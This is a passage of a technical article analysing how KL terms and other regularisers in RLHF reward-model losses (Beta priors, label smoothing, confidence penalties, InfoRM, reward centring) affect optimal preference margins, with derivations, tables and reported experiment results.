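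The formula is older. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) studied evidential deep learning, in which a classifier outputs a distribution over class probabilities. They used the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes, and showed that several published losses all pull the network towards the prior's parameters plus $\nu$ times the true label probabilities. Theorem 3.2 is the case with two classes where the label is always the same. Shen and colleagues drew a much less favourable conclusion from the formula, for reasons that also apply to reward models.

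### The prior as imaginary votes

In ordinary Bayesian updating, a $\mathrm{Beta}(a_0,b_0)$ prior becomes a $\mathrm{Beta}(a_0+k,\,b_0+l)$ posterior after $k$ votes for A and $l$ votes for B. The prior has the same effect as $a_0$ earlier votes for A and $b_0$ for B. *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability* (2020), the work that inspired Hong and colleagues' loss, calls these votes "pseudo counts".

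A uniform prior amounts to one imaginary vote each way. When $\lambda(N)=1$, one real vote for A makes the tally 2 to 1, so the optimal predicted probability of A is two thirds. When $\lambda(N)=0.1$, the same vote has ten times the weight, and the tally is 11 to 1. With sixteen votes for A and $\lambda(N)=0.1$, it is 161 to 1. The imaginary vote for B keeps the margin finite for the same reason a real one would.

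Adding identical rows to the training set doesn't change the optimum, because each row brings its own KL term. The total loss for a hundred identical rows is a hundred times the loss for one, so at $\lambda(N)=0.1$ the optimum is Beta(11, 1) in both cases. The best margin is therefore 2.40 whether one person made a choice once or a hundred people made it independently. In Bayesian updating, by contrast, real votes eventually outweigh the prior, and a hundred unanimous annotators would take a uniform prior to Beta(101, 1).

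Shen and colleagues make this objection to the whole family of losses. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of data should shrink as the dataset grows, but the target distribution doesn't depend on its size. They trained image classifiers on samples of increasing size and found that this kind of uncertainty stayed almost constant on held-out images, even as accuracy improved.

The best concentration, $a_0+b_0+N/\lambda$, doesn't depend on the labels. At $\lambda(N)=0.1$ it is 12 whether annotators agree unanimously on a pair or split evenly. At the optimum, the network's confidence output would therefore vary only with the number of examples it is given. Hong and colleagues report that $\tau$ rises with the number of examples and treat this as a sign of calibration, but under this formula $\tau$ would rise even if the examples were irrelevant to the pair.

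### Pairs on which annotators disagree

If a share $p$ of annotators prefers A, the same merging argument applies to the average loss. The share $1-p$ who choose B contribute terms in $\log(1-z)$, which combine with the other half of the prior. The target becomes $\mathrm{Beta}(a_0+p\nu,\ b_0+(1-p)\nu)$, with mean

$$\mu^* = \frac{a_0+p\nu}{a_0+b_0+\nu}.$$

For a 70–30 split, a uniform prior and $\lambda(N)=0.1$, the optimal prediction is 8/12, or about 0.67. The ordinary loss already had a finite optimum for this pair, at the correct value of 0.7, and the KL term moves the prediction away from it. The best margins show the same shift for every split except an even one.

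| Share preferring A | Ordinary loss | $\lambda(N)=1$ | $\lambda(N)=0.1$ | $\lambda(N)=0.00625$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.55 | 1.61 | 2.14 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.68 | 2.29 | 4.12 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 | 2.40 | 5.08 |

A strong KL term compresses the upper end of the margin scale. At a weight of 0.1, the margin for a response that wins 99% of the time is only 0.1 below the margin for one that always wins, and at a weight of 1 the two margins are almost equal. At a weight of 0.00625, contested pairs keep nearly their correct margins, but a pair in which one response always wins gets odds of 161 to 1.

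If a network memorises the single label recorded for each pair, the last line of the table applies to every pair. The network treats a pair that would split annotators 55–45 the same as one that would split them 99–1, because the dataset contains only one choice for each. With a KL weight of 0.1, both get a margin of 2.40. That is too large even for a 70–30 pair, where any margin above about 1.8 has a higher expected log loss than predicting an even split.

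The weight therefore amounts to an assumption about how often annotators agree. Suppose the network has memorised one label and a second annotator would agree with it 75% of the time. The best prediction for the second annotator is then 0.75, which is the value of $\mu^*$ when $\lambda(N)=0.5$. If people split 70–30 on every pair, two annotators would agree 58% of the time and the right weight would be about 2.6. A weight of 0.1 is right when annotators agree 92% of the time, and 0.00625 is right when they agree 99.4% of the time.

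Reducing the weight as $N$ grows has some justification. Sixteen examples give the network much more information than one about whose taste it has to predict, and people who share a taste should agree more often. But $\lambda/N$ depends only on the number of examples, so sixteen contradictory examples weaken the prior as much as sixteen consistent ones.

*Bi-level Meta-Policy Control for Dynamic Uncertainty Calibration in Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) argues that, in losses of this type, the best $\lambda$ changes during training and a fixed prior can't adapt to noisy labels or changes in the data. It proposes a second network that adjusts the loss during training. Hong and colleagues consider a simpler improvement in which each pair gets its own prior when there is evidence for one. They mention simulated personas and votes among several preference models as possible sources.

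Suppose five preference models vote on a pair and their votes are added to the uniform prior. If they favour A by four to one, the prior is Beta(5, 2), and an annotator's choice of A with $\lambda(N)=0.1$ gives a best margin of $\log(15/2)$, or 2.01. If they favour B by four to one, the same choice gives $\log(12/5)$, or 0.88. Unlike with the uniform prior alone, the optimum would then depend on whether the annotator's choice agrees with the majority vote. Hong and colleagues settle for the uniform prior because annotations that judge each pair by the standard in its examples are hard to collect.

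Choosing $\lambda$ by how well the model detects unfamiliar inputs could make margins worse. Shen and colleagues tried weights from 0.0001 to 0.1 on image classifiers and found that smaller weights always improved detection. In a reward model, a weight of 0.0001 would put the best margin at 9.21, close to the boundary the KL term is meant to avoid.

### How the push against a growing margin works

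Lemma 3.1 in the revised paper describes the gradient when $\mu$ is close to 1. If $\tau$ is held fixed, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin approaches

$$\frac{\lambda(N)\,b_0}{\tau(1-\mu)}.$$

The slope is positive, so gradient descent reduces the margin. Since $1/(1-\mu) = 1+e^m$, the slope grows exponentially with the margin, whereas the slope of the ordinary loss decays exponentially towards zero. The exact slopes for a uniform prior, $\lambda(N)=0.1$ and $\tau=12$ are as follows.

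| Margin | Slope of ordinary loss | Slope with the KL term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.269 | −0.254 |
| 3 | −0.0474 | +0.095 |
| 5 | −0.00669 | +1.15 |
| 10 | −0.0000454 | +183 |

The KL term makes very little difference at a margin of 1. The gradient of the loss changes sign at a margin of 2.40, and above that the push back towards smaller margins quickly becomes very strong.

In training, however, $\tau$ is free to move. The second half of the lemma says that the same edge pushes $\tau$ upwards, with strength $\lambda(N)b_0/(\tau^2(1-\mu))$, and a larger $\tau$ weakens the push on the margin. Suppose the confidence output keeps pace with the margin so that $\tau = 1+e^m$ and the network outputs $\mathrm{Beta}(e^m,1)$. Write $d = m-m^*$ for the distance past the optimum. With a uniform prior, the loss then exceeds its minimum by exactly

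$$\lambda(N)\,\big(d + e^{-d} - 1\big).$$

This grows almost linearly. At a margin of 10, its slope is just under 0.1, compared with 183 when $\tau$ stays at 12. This fits the voting interpretation, in which a dissenting vote adds about one unit of loss per unit of margin and the imaginary vote has weight $\lambda(N)$.

A network is unlikely to follow this path very far, because a margin of 10 would need a $\tau$ of about 22,000 and softplus grows only in proportion to the confidence score. In practice the KL term probably grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. Even linear growth is unbounded, which is enough for a finite optimum, but at $\lambda(N)=0.00625$ its slope is below 0.01.

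### One network for many pairs

The theorem assumes $\mu$ and $\tau$ can be chosen freely for a single pair. A reward model has to produce them for every pair from the same weights, so it often can't reach every pair's optimum. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, with $\lambda(N)=0.1$ each time. Each pair's best margin is 2.40, but the margin between A and C has to equal the sum of the other two. The best compromise has equal margins for A–B and B–C, between 1.2 and 2.4, because widening them would lower the loss on all three pairs if they were below 1.2, and narrowing them would do so if they were above 2.4.

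Margins on the training pairs stay finite in a shared network too. The argument needs a lower limit on the cost of a large margin that holds whatever $\tau$ is. For any function $f$, a standard inequality says

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \ge \mathbb{E}_q[f] - \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^f].$$

Take $p$ to be the target $\mathrm{Beta}(1+\nu,1)$ and $f(z) = -(1-z)/(1-\mu)$. The first expectation is −1, because the mean of $q$ is $\mu$. The second is at most $(1+\nu)(1-\mu)$, because the density of $p$ never exceeds $1+\nu$. Since $-\log(1-\mu) = \log(1+e^m)$ is greater than $m$,

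$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \ge m - \log(1+\nu) - 1 = m - m^* - 1.$$

For every choice of $\tau$, a pair with margin $m$ has a loss at least $\lambda(N)(m-m^*-1)$ above its own minimum. Large negative margins also give a high loss, because the first term of the loss is at least $-\log\mu$, which exceeds $-m$.

The network weights whose average training loss is no higher than it was at the start form a sublevel set. Each pair's loss has a minimum, so low losses on some pairs can't offset an unlimited loss on another. With a finite number of pairs, every training margin in the set is therefore bounded. This holds for any architecture, provided that the average training loss ends no higher than it began.

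The bound is useful on average but very loose for an individual pair. Suppose every pair has $\lambda(N)=0.1$ and the average loss is 0.05 above its minimum. Then the average margin is at most 3.9, and fewer than 8% of pairs can have a margin of 10 or more. But if a single pair out of 51,200 accounted for all the excess, the inequality would allow it a margin of more than 25,000. The argument also does not bound the weights, because the loss does not prevent changes to them that leave every training margin and every $\tau$ unchanged.

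### Wrong labels, unseen responses and the policy's reward

Hong and colleagues' guarantee that preference probabilities will not converge to 1 holds for a single pair with a fixed $\lambda(N)$, but as $\lambda(N)$ falls, the optimal probability moves back towards 1. With $\lambda=0.1$, a thousand examples would give an optimal margin of 9.21 and a preference probability of 0.9999. The optimal margin grows slowly but without bound, by about 0.69 each time $N$ doubles.

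The guarantee also covers only confidence, not which response ranks higher. With a uniform prior, the best $\mu$ for a single label is always above one half, so a network with enough capacity still fits every label, including the wrong ones. In Zhu and colleagues' three-option example, a KL term with $\lambda(N)=0.1$ reduces the worthless option's lead over the best one from infinity to 2.40, but a policy that picks the highest-scoring option still picks the worthless one. The reward model can therefore overfit even at the exact optimum of the new loss.

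The theorem gives no bound for responses outside the training set, because the KL term applies only to pairs in the data. Suppose a reward model has learned only that annotators prefer longer answers, and the utility it assigns rises in proportion to length. In every training pair the preferred answer is 100 words longer, and with $\lambda(N)=0.1$ the model reaches the ideal margin of 2.40. If a policy later produces an answer 1,000 words longer than its rival, the margin is 24, and the model assigns a probability of about one in 26 billion to an annotator preferring the shorter answer.

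The confidence output doesn't help much either. Ideally it would return to the prior on unfamiliar text, but nothing in the loss makes it do so. Shen and colleagues discuss this weakness in networks that, like this reward model, output the parameters of the distribution directly, since those parameters can take arbitrary values on unseen inputs. Some methods also train the network to return the prior on inputs chosen to be unfamiliar, but this brought no clear advantage in Shen and colleagues' image experiments. They had more success training several models on different subsets of the data and then teaching a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions, though the extra models require considerably more computation.

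A further gap opens when Hong and colleagues use the model to train a policy. The reward they give a response is not its utility but

$$R(x,y) = \mathrm{softplus}(s)\times u.$$

The reward-model loss depends only on the difference between the two utilities and the sum of the two softplus terms. So it doesn't determine the level of the utilities or how the confidence is split between the responses, and the product depends on both.

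At the exact optimum for $\lambda(N)=0.1$, a pair's utilities differ by 2.4 and its softplus terms sum to 11. Response A could have a utility of −1 and a softplus term of 10, and response B a utility of −3.4 and a softplus term of 1. The model then predicts that 92% of annotators prefer A, but B gets the higher reward, −3.4 compared with −10 for A. Adding 5 to both utilities leaves the loss unchanged but changes the rewards to 40 for A and 1.6 for B. The reward worked in Hong and colleagues' mathematics experiment, so training presumably avoided such combinations there, but the theorem doesn't exclude them.

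## Do other KL terms and other regularisers also give a finite optimum?

An ordinary reward model, with one score per response and no confidence output, also has a finite best margin on a unanimous pair if training adds a KL term between its predicted preference and a 50/50 preference. The best margin depends on the direction of the KL. With a weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, it is 3.04 when the 50/50 preference is the first argument and 10.0 when the model's prediction is. Some penalties on the model's internal representation, however, let the margin grow without limit.

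### Label smoothing

If the coin stands first, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(\tfrac12)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\mu)\big) = -\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\log\mu - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\log(1-\mu) - \lambda\log 2.$$

Adding this to $-\log\mu$ gives the loss for $1+\lambda/2$ votes for A and $\lambda/2$ votes for B, apart from a constant. The formula for repeated votes then gives

$$\mu^* = \frac{1+\lambda/2}{1+\lambda}, \qquad m^* = \log\Big(1+\frac{2}{\lambda}\Big),$$

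so the best margin is 3.04 for $\lambda=0.1$ and 1.10 for $\lambda=1$.

Developers usually call this label smoothing and write it by replacing the label 1 with $1-\varepsilon$. The two forms have the same optimum when $\varepsilon = \lambda/(2+2\lambda)$. *Would I Lie To You?* (Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović, 2024) proves that the smoothed pairwise loss is convex, with its minimum at a margin of $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ ($\lambda=0.25$), this margin is 2.20. The paper's experiments use a variant that smooths each score separately. It pulls the preferred response's score towards 2.20 and the rejected one's towards −2.20, which doubles the optimal margin and also fixes the absolute level of the scores.

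For a single pair, label smoothing and the uniform Beta prior give the same best margin if label smoothing's $\lambda$ is twice the Beta term's weight $\lambda(N)$. When a share $p$ of annotators prefers A, the best prediction under label smoothing is $(p+\lambda/2)/(1+\lambda)$. Substituting $\lambda = 2\lambda(N)$ gives the formula for the uniform Beta prior, whatever the value of $p$. The Beta version adds only its concentration.

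A finite margin doesn't necessarily improve a reward model's choices. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) included label smoothing as a baseline in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. With 400,000 training comparisons, it lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 71.5% on held-out comparisons and from 73.4% to 72.1% on the HHH-Alignment benchmark. With 40,000, it raised accuracy on MT-Bench from 69.1% to 71.9% but lowered it on held-out comparisons and HHH-Alignment. Like the Beta prior, label smoothing changes the confidence for a single label but not which response ranks higher.

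### The confidence penalty

Reversing the KL gives

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(\mu)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\tfrac12)\big) = \lambda\big(\log 2 - H(\mu)\big),$$

where $H(\mu)$ is the entropy of the prediction. This term penalises low entropy, meaning confident predictions. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, call it the confidence penalty. They point out that a model's output probabilities have a natural scale, whereas the importance of one weight depends on all the others. Weight decay lacks this advantage.

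In Pereyra and colleagues' paper, the formula connecting label smoothing to the confidence penalty has a minus sign before the KL, apparently by mistake. With that sign, the loss would fall to minus infinity as $\mu$ approaches 1. *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence* (2019) writes the reversed KL with a plus sign and recovers the entropy penalty.

The slope of the full loss with respect to the margin is

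$$(1-\mu)(\lambda\mu m - 1).$$

Under the confidence penalty, the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin $m$ is zero when $\lambda m = 1+e^{-m}$, which gives a best margin of about 10.0 for $\lambda=0.1$ and 1.28 for $\lambda=1$. For small $\lambda$, the best margin is close to $1/\lambda$, whereas under label smoothing it grows only as the logarithm of $1/\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.01$, the best margin is 100 under the confidence penalty and 5.30 under label smoothing.

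The confidence penalty distorts the margins of contested pairs less than label smoothing does. If 99% of annotators prefer A, the correct margin is 4.60. With $\lambda=0.1$, the best margin is 4.08 under the confidence penalty and 2.85 under label smoothing. However, a penalty that has so little effect at a margin of 4 also does very little to limit a margin that keeps growing.

### What happens at large margins

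The table below gives the slope of each full loss for a unanimous pair, with a KL weight of 0.1.

| Margin | Confidence penalty | Label smoothing | Beta prior, $\tau=12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.034 | −0.002 | +0.095 |
| 5 | −0.003 | +0.043 | +1.15 |
| 10 | about 0 | +0.050 | +183 |
| 20 | +0.000000002 | +0.050 | about +4,000,000 |

Under label smoothing, the slope tends to $\lambda/2$ as the margin grows, so margins of 20 and 200 are pushed back with almost the same strength. The Beta prior's push grows exponentially with the margin only if the concentration is fixed. If the concentration increases at the same rate as the margin, the push matches that of label smoothing with twice the weight.

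With the confidence penalty, the optimum is finite, at a margin of 10.0, but the loss around it is almost flat. Above the optimum, the loss rises most steeply at a margin of about 11, where its slope is only 0.0000017. Every margin above about 9, however large, has a loss within 0.000005 of the minimum.

A weak confidence penalty therefore has little effect in a training run of ordinary length. The next table extends the earlier calculation to the two penalties, again for one comparison whose margin starts at zero.

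| Training time | No penalty | Confidence penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | Label smoothing, $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 4.18 | 3.04 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 6.15 | 3.04 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 7.95 | 3.04 |

With label smoothing, the margin has settled by a training time of 100. With the confidence penalty, it would take a training time of about 400,000 to reach even 9.9, so in practice the margin depends on how long training runs, as it does with the ordinary loss.

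Pereyra and colleagues suggest keeping the penalty weak early in training, for quick convergence, and strengthening it later. With a reward model, the penalty would have to be strengthened before the margins grow large. If $\lambda$ rose from 0.1 to 1 when a pair already had a margin of 10, the best margin would drop to 1.28, but the loss's slope at 10 would be only 0.0004, so training would reduce the margin very slowly.

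The difference between the two regularisers matters more when pairs share weights. Suppose a model can detect only length, and one pair's difference in length is ten times the other's. Its margin is then always ten times as large too. With $\lambda=0.1$, label smoothing gives margins of 4.5 and 0.45. The smaller margin doesn't reach 3.04 because the larger would then be 30.4, where the penalty is too large. The confidence penalty gives margins of about 100 and 10. Its slope is almost zero at 100, so the pair with the smaller difference in length determines the shared weight.

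The argument that bounded every training margin under the Beta prior also works for label smoothing, since each extra unit of margin eventually adds $\lambda/2$ to the loss. The argument fails for the confidence penalty, because $\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Bern}(\mu)\|\mathrm{Bern}(\tfrac12))$ can't exceed $\log 2$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the penalty for an infinite margin would add 0.069 to the loss, a tenth of the loss at a margin of zero.

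Pereyra and colleagues' experiments don't show which penalty a reward model should use. The confidence penalty and label smoothing both improved results on most of their tasks. The confidence penalty did better at predicting the next word of a text, while label smoothing did better in one of the speech recognition tests. The best weight for the confidence penalty ranged from 0.1 for small photographs to 2.5 for translation. In a two-outcome problem, those weights would give best margins of 10.0 and 0.62, so a weight taken from another task could leave the margin almost unrestrained or shrink it far too much.

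### A KL term on the reward model's latent representation

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, apply a KL term inside the reward model, before it computes a score. They want to remove details of the text that have nothing to do with preferences. An encoder turns each response into a Gaussian distribution over a latent vector, a compressed description of the text. Training draws a random sample $s$ from this distribution, and a small network $g$, the decoder, turns the sample into a score. With $\lambda$ as the weight, the loss is

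$$-\log\sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big) + \lambda\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_w\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)) + \mathrm{KL}(p_l\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I))\big],$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the latent distributions of the preferred and rejected responses and $\mathcal N(0,I)$ is a standard Gaussian. The KL is zero if a response's latent distribution is the standard Gaussian, which would carry no information about the text.

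This KL term does not contain the score, so by itself it can't bound the margin. Suppose the decoder used the means of the latent distributions instead of random samples, and the means were 0.1 and −0.1. A decoder weight of 100 would give a margin of 20, and a weight of 1,000 would give a margin of 200, but the KL would be the same in both cases.

Random sampling changes this because, when the two latent distributions overlap, some samples come out in the wrong order and have the same effect as dissenting votes. Scaling up the decoder increases the loss on each of these samples.

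The simplest case has one latent dimension, with means $\delta$ and $-\delta$ and a common standard deviation $\omega$. For any fixed encoder, the decoder that minimises the average loss makes the margin equal to the log odds that the two samples are in the right order. The margin then averages $4\delta^2/\omega^2$, and the smallest total KL for a given $\delta/\omega$ is $\log(1+\delta^2/\omega^2)$. Minimising the total loss at $\lambda=0.1$ gives an average margin of about 11.4, with the samples in the wrong order just under 1% of the time. If $\lambda$ is 1 or more, the best margin is zero, because separating the two responses increases the weighted KL term by more than it reduces the preference loss.

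InfoRM's loss can therefore have a finite optimum, but only because the KL term keeps the latent distributions overlapping and because the sampling noise penalises overconfidence. At $\lambda=0.1$ the optimum is much higher than the 3.04 from label smoothing.

The KL term limits how much information the latent carries, and the preference loss determines which information is kept. A feature such as length is kept if it predicts the training labels, even when annotators don't care about length itself, so the method probably cannot separate all spurious features from real ones. An extended version of the work, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), keeps the encoder but adds a second penalty during policy training, on responses whose latents lie far from those of the starting policy's responses. It adds this penalty because learned reward models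 are hard to make robust.

### A KL term on the type of user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use a latent variable for a different purpose. Some people prefer short answers and others prefer detailed ones, and a single reward model averages over them. Their encoder reads several of one user's choices and produces a Gaussian distribution $q(z)$ over a latent user type $z$. The reward then depends on both the response and the type:

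$$-\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $p(z)$ is a fixed prior. In their derivation $\lambda$ is 1.

If all users agree on a pair, the reward model can ignore $z$. The encoder can then return the prior for every user, so the KL is zero while the margin grows without limit. If users disagree about a pair and the dataset contains both choices, the noise in $z$ can keep the margin finite, because a sample for one type of user sometimes looks like a sample for the other. But if the dataset contains only one label for the pair, the network can memorise that label from the text alone.

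Training for one epoch also gives less protection here than usual. Poddar and colleagues found that large datasets needed four or eight copies of each labelled pair, each copy with different example choices from the same user, so the network trains on the same label several times in a single pass.

They also report that the scale of the learned rewards varied vastly with $z$, and attribute this to comparisons containing no information about scale. However, their example compares scores of 100 and 50 with scores of 50 and 0. The margin is 50 in both cases, so the example shows that the level is undetermined, not that the scale is. A more direct explanation would be that margins grow at different speeds for different users.

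Their remedy replaces the reward of a response with its average probability of beating other responses in the data. This keeps every reward between 0 and 1 but doesn't shrink the underlying margins. A response that beats all the others by a margin of 5 gets 0.993 and one that beats them by 10 gets 0.99995, so favouring the second adds little to the policy's expected reward.

The KL term can also remove all information about users from the latent, a problem called posterior collapse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this when they trained models with Poddar and colleagues' method. They reversed all of a user's choices and checked whether the encoder's output changed. On a simple dataset about pets, a model with three billion parameters gave the reversed user a latent mean with the opposite sign. A model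 with eight billion parameters gave both users nearly the same distribution, so its latent held no information about their preferences. Collapse also occurred on more varied data with two or four types of user.

If the posterior collapses completely to the prior, the KL term is zero and only the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss remains. For a pair of responses that all users rank the same way, the optimum of that loss is an infinite margin. Kim and Kim's correction trains the encoder to give users with opposite preferences latent means that point in opposite directions. This helps to preserve differences between users, but it doesn't limit the margin between two responses.

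### Keeping the model's ability to write

Yang and colleagues regularise the hidden states that the reward model shares with the language model it started from. A newly added reward layer starts with random weights, and training through it can damage useful features in the rest of the network. They therefore keep the original output layer for text and train both layers together:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}}.$$

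The simplest $\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$ trains the network to assign a high probability to the text of preferred responses, so the hidden states must remain useful for generating text as well as for scoring it.

This does not create a finite optimum. If the reward layer ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up its weights still lowers the reward loss, and $\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$ stays the same because the hidden states and the text layer don't change. The method may well improve the ranking of unfamiliar responses, but something else has to stop the margins growing.

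Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović protect their model's writing ability by penalising the squared distance between its current and original weights. Like weight decay, this penalty gives finite margins when it includes the reward layer's weights, but the size of the margins depends on the scale of the features.

### Penalties on the scores themselves

A more direct approach is to put a prior on the score of each response. Hong and colleagues mention Gaussian and Dirichlet priors that were used in older Bayesian treatments of the Bradley-Terry model. With only two responses, a Dirichlet prior on their relative strengths is a Beta prior on the preference probability.

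A Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $v$ adds $r^2/(2v)$ to the loss for each response. The cheapest way to produce a margin $m$ is with scores of $m/2$ and $-m/2$, so the prior fixes the level of the scores as well as the margin. After $n$ unanimous votes, the best margin satisfies

$$m(1+e^m) = 2nv.$$

With $v=1$, the best margin is 0.67 after one vote, 2.13 after ten and 3.91 after a hundred. Repeated votes raise the margin here, unlike in the Beta-prior loss, because the prior applies once per response rather than once per row. If a developer added the penalty to every training row, repeated votes would no longer have this effect.

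Reward centring looks similar but has a different effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to combine the scores of several reward models, for instance by taking their median. The median means little if each model adds its own arbitrary constant to the scores for a prompt. They therefore penalise the squared sum of the two scores in each pair:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l) + \eta\,(r_w+r_l)^2,$$

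where $\eta$ is a small positive weight. In the sky example, centring would change the scores from 1.5 and 0.3 to 0.6 and −0.6, but the margin would still be 1.2. Scores of $M$ and $-M$ sum to zero for every $M$, so the penalty is zero while the preference loss, $\log(1+e^{-2M})$, keeps falling as $M$ grows. Centring fixes the offset and leaves the best margin at infinity.

An exception occurs when a response wins one comparison and loses another. If A beats B and B beats C, centring both pairs exactly would give A and C the same score, which contradicts the labels. The optimum is therefore finite, with a margin of 2.82 in each comparison when $\eta=0.01$. Most responses in preference datasets appear in only one comparison, so developers can't rely on this effect.

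The table summarises the optimum for one unanimous pair whose responses appear in no other comparison. The margins in brackets are for a weight of 0.1.

| Method | What it penalises | Finite best margin? | What sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Beta prior | KL from the predicted Beta distribution to the prior | Yes (2.40) | $\log(1+1/\lambda(N))$ |
| Label smoothing | KL from a fair coin to the prediction | Yes (3.04) | $\log(1+2/\lambda)$ |
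| Confidence penalty | KL from the prediction to a fair coin | Yes (10.0), but the loss is almost flat around it | $\lambda m = 1+e^{-m}$ |
| InfoRM | Information in each response's latent | Yes (about 11.4 in the simplest case) | $\lambda$, together with the sampling noise |
| Variational preference learning | Information in the user's latent type | No | – |
| Hidden-state regularisation | Loss of the ability to generate text | No | – |
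| Distance from the original weights | Changes to the weights, including the reward layer | Yes | The penalty's weight and the scale of the features |
| Gaussian prior on scores | Large scores in either direction | Yes | The prior's variance and the number of votes |
| Reward centring | A non-zero sum of the two scores | No | – |

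## What do experiments show about overfitted and KL-regularised reward models?

Reward models lose accuracy on responses from unfamiliar language models, and some regularisers recover a little of that accuracy. In a 2026 ablation, a KL term towards a Beta prior made a reward model follow the examples in its prompt much more closely. None of the experiments below isolates the effect of a finite margin on the final trained policy.

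### New prompts and new sources of responses

In their 2025 robustness paper, Hong and colleagues ran four tests, pairing either prompts seen in training or new prompts with responses from either the language models used in training or other models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard instead of human annotators, and trained new reward models on its choice between two responses to each of 51,200 prompts. The training responses came from 17 language models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2. Four other models, including Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, supplied the responses for the tests with new models.

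The test with familiar prompts and sources measures accuracy. The other three use Kendall's $\tau$, the share of response pairs the model orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Without ties, the share ordered correctly is $(1+\tau)/2$, which makes all four tests comparable. A three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with the ordinary loss ordered 85.0% of pairs correctly when prompts and sources were both familiar, 85.3% when only the prompts were new, 79.6% when only the sources were new, and 79.4% when both were new.

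This model scored no worse on new prompts, but it scored almost six points lower on responses from new sources. This is a bad sign for policy training, because a policy becomes a new source of responses as it changes. Some of the drop may instead be due to which new models were used. All four are fairly small, and their responses may be closer in quality than those of a group that ranges from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. Responses of similar quality are harder to rank, even for a model that hasn't overfitted.

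### Growth in the hidden states

Hong and colleagues trace the problem to the network's final hidden state $h$. The score is $w^\top h$, so a margin can grow through the last layer's weights $w$ or through the difference between two hidden states. In their experiments the length of $w$ stayed close to its starting value of 1. The gradient on $w$ is proportional to

$$(1-\sigma(m))\,\|h_w - h_l\|,$$

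where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses. Early in training the two hidden states are nearly the same, so the second factor is small. Later the margin is large, so the first factor is small. The hidden states did most of the growing instead. The average distance between $h_w$ and $h_l$ rose throughout a single pass through the data, and a long tail of pairs moved much further apart than the rest. Weight decay on the last layer would have done little to stop this.

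They hypothesise that excessive spread in the lengths of the hidden states is a major cause of overfitting. To test this, they compared the ordinary loss with four alternatives:

- A hinge loss, $\max(0, c-m)$, stops pushing once the margin reaches a fixed value $c$.
- A normalised loss divides the margin by $\sqrt{r_w^2+r_l^2}$, so the overall scale of the scores has no effect.
- A boosted loss adds separate terms that push $r_w$ up and $r_l$ down.
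- Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR) penalises the average score in a batch for differing from zero.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in the right order for the same Qwen2.5 model, with $\tau$ converted as above.

| Loss | Both familiar | New prompts | New sources | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0 | 85.3 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Hinge | 84.9 | 84.9 | 78.9 | 78.4 |
| Normalised | 82.7 | 83.0 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
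| Boosted | 84.5 | 84.3 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| BSR | 85.4 | 86.0 | 80.0 | 80.5 |

The boosted loss did worse than the ordinary one, as the hypothesis predicts. BSR did best and also narrowed the spread of hidden-state lengths, but its gains were modest. When both the prompts and the sources were new, they ranged from 0.04 to 1.2 points across the four models compared.

The results for the hinge and normalised losses are harder to reconcile with the idea that unbounded margins cause the damage. Both losses remove the incentive for ever-larger margins, but that is evidently not enough to make a reward model generalise. The hinge loss, which has a minimum at a finite margin, helped only slightly on two Llama models and hurt on two Qwen models when both prompts and sources were new. The normalised loss did worst in every test, although its margin cannot exceed $\sqrt2$, which caps the predicted probability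 at 0.80.

### Does a zero-sum penalty bound the margin?

BSR adds the following penalty to the ordinary loss, with $B$ the set of pairs in a batch and $\eta$ the weight:

$$\eta\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big(r_{i,w}+r_{i,l}\big)\right)^2.$$

In theory, the batch sum-to-zero penalty doesn't bound the margin. Like the reward-centring penalty, it is zero when the scores in each pair are $M$ and $-M$, however large $M$ is. It is looser than reward centring because it only requires the scores to sum to zero across the whole batch.

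Random batches make it slightly stricter than it looks. Let $a$ be the average of the two scores in a pair. Over random batches, the expected penalty is

$$\eta\left(\mathbb{E}[a]^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{|B|}\right),$$

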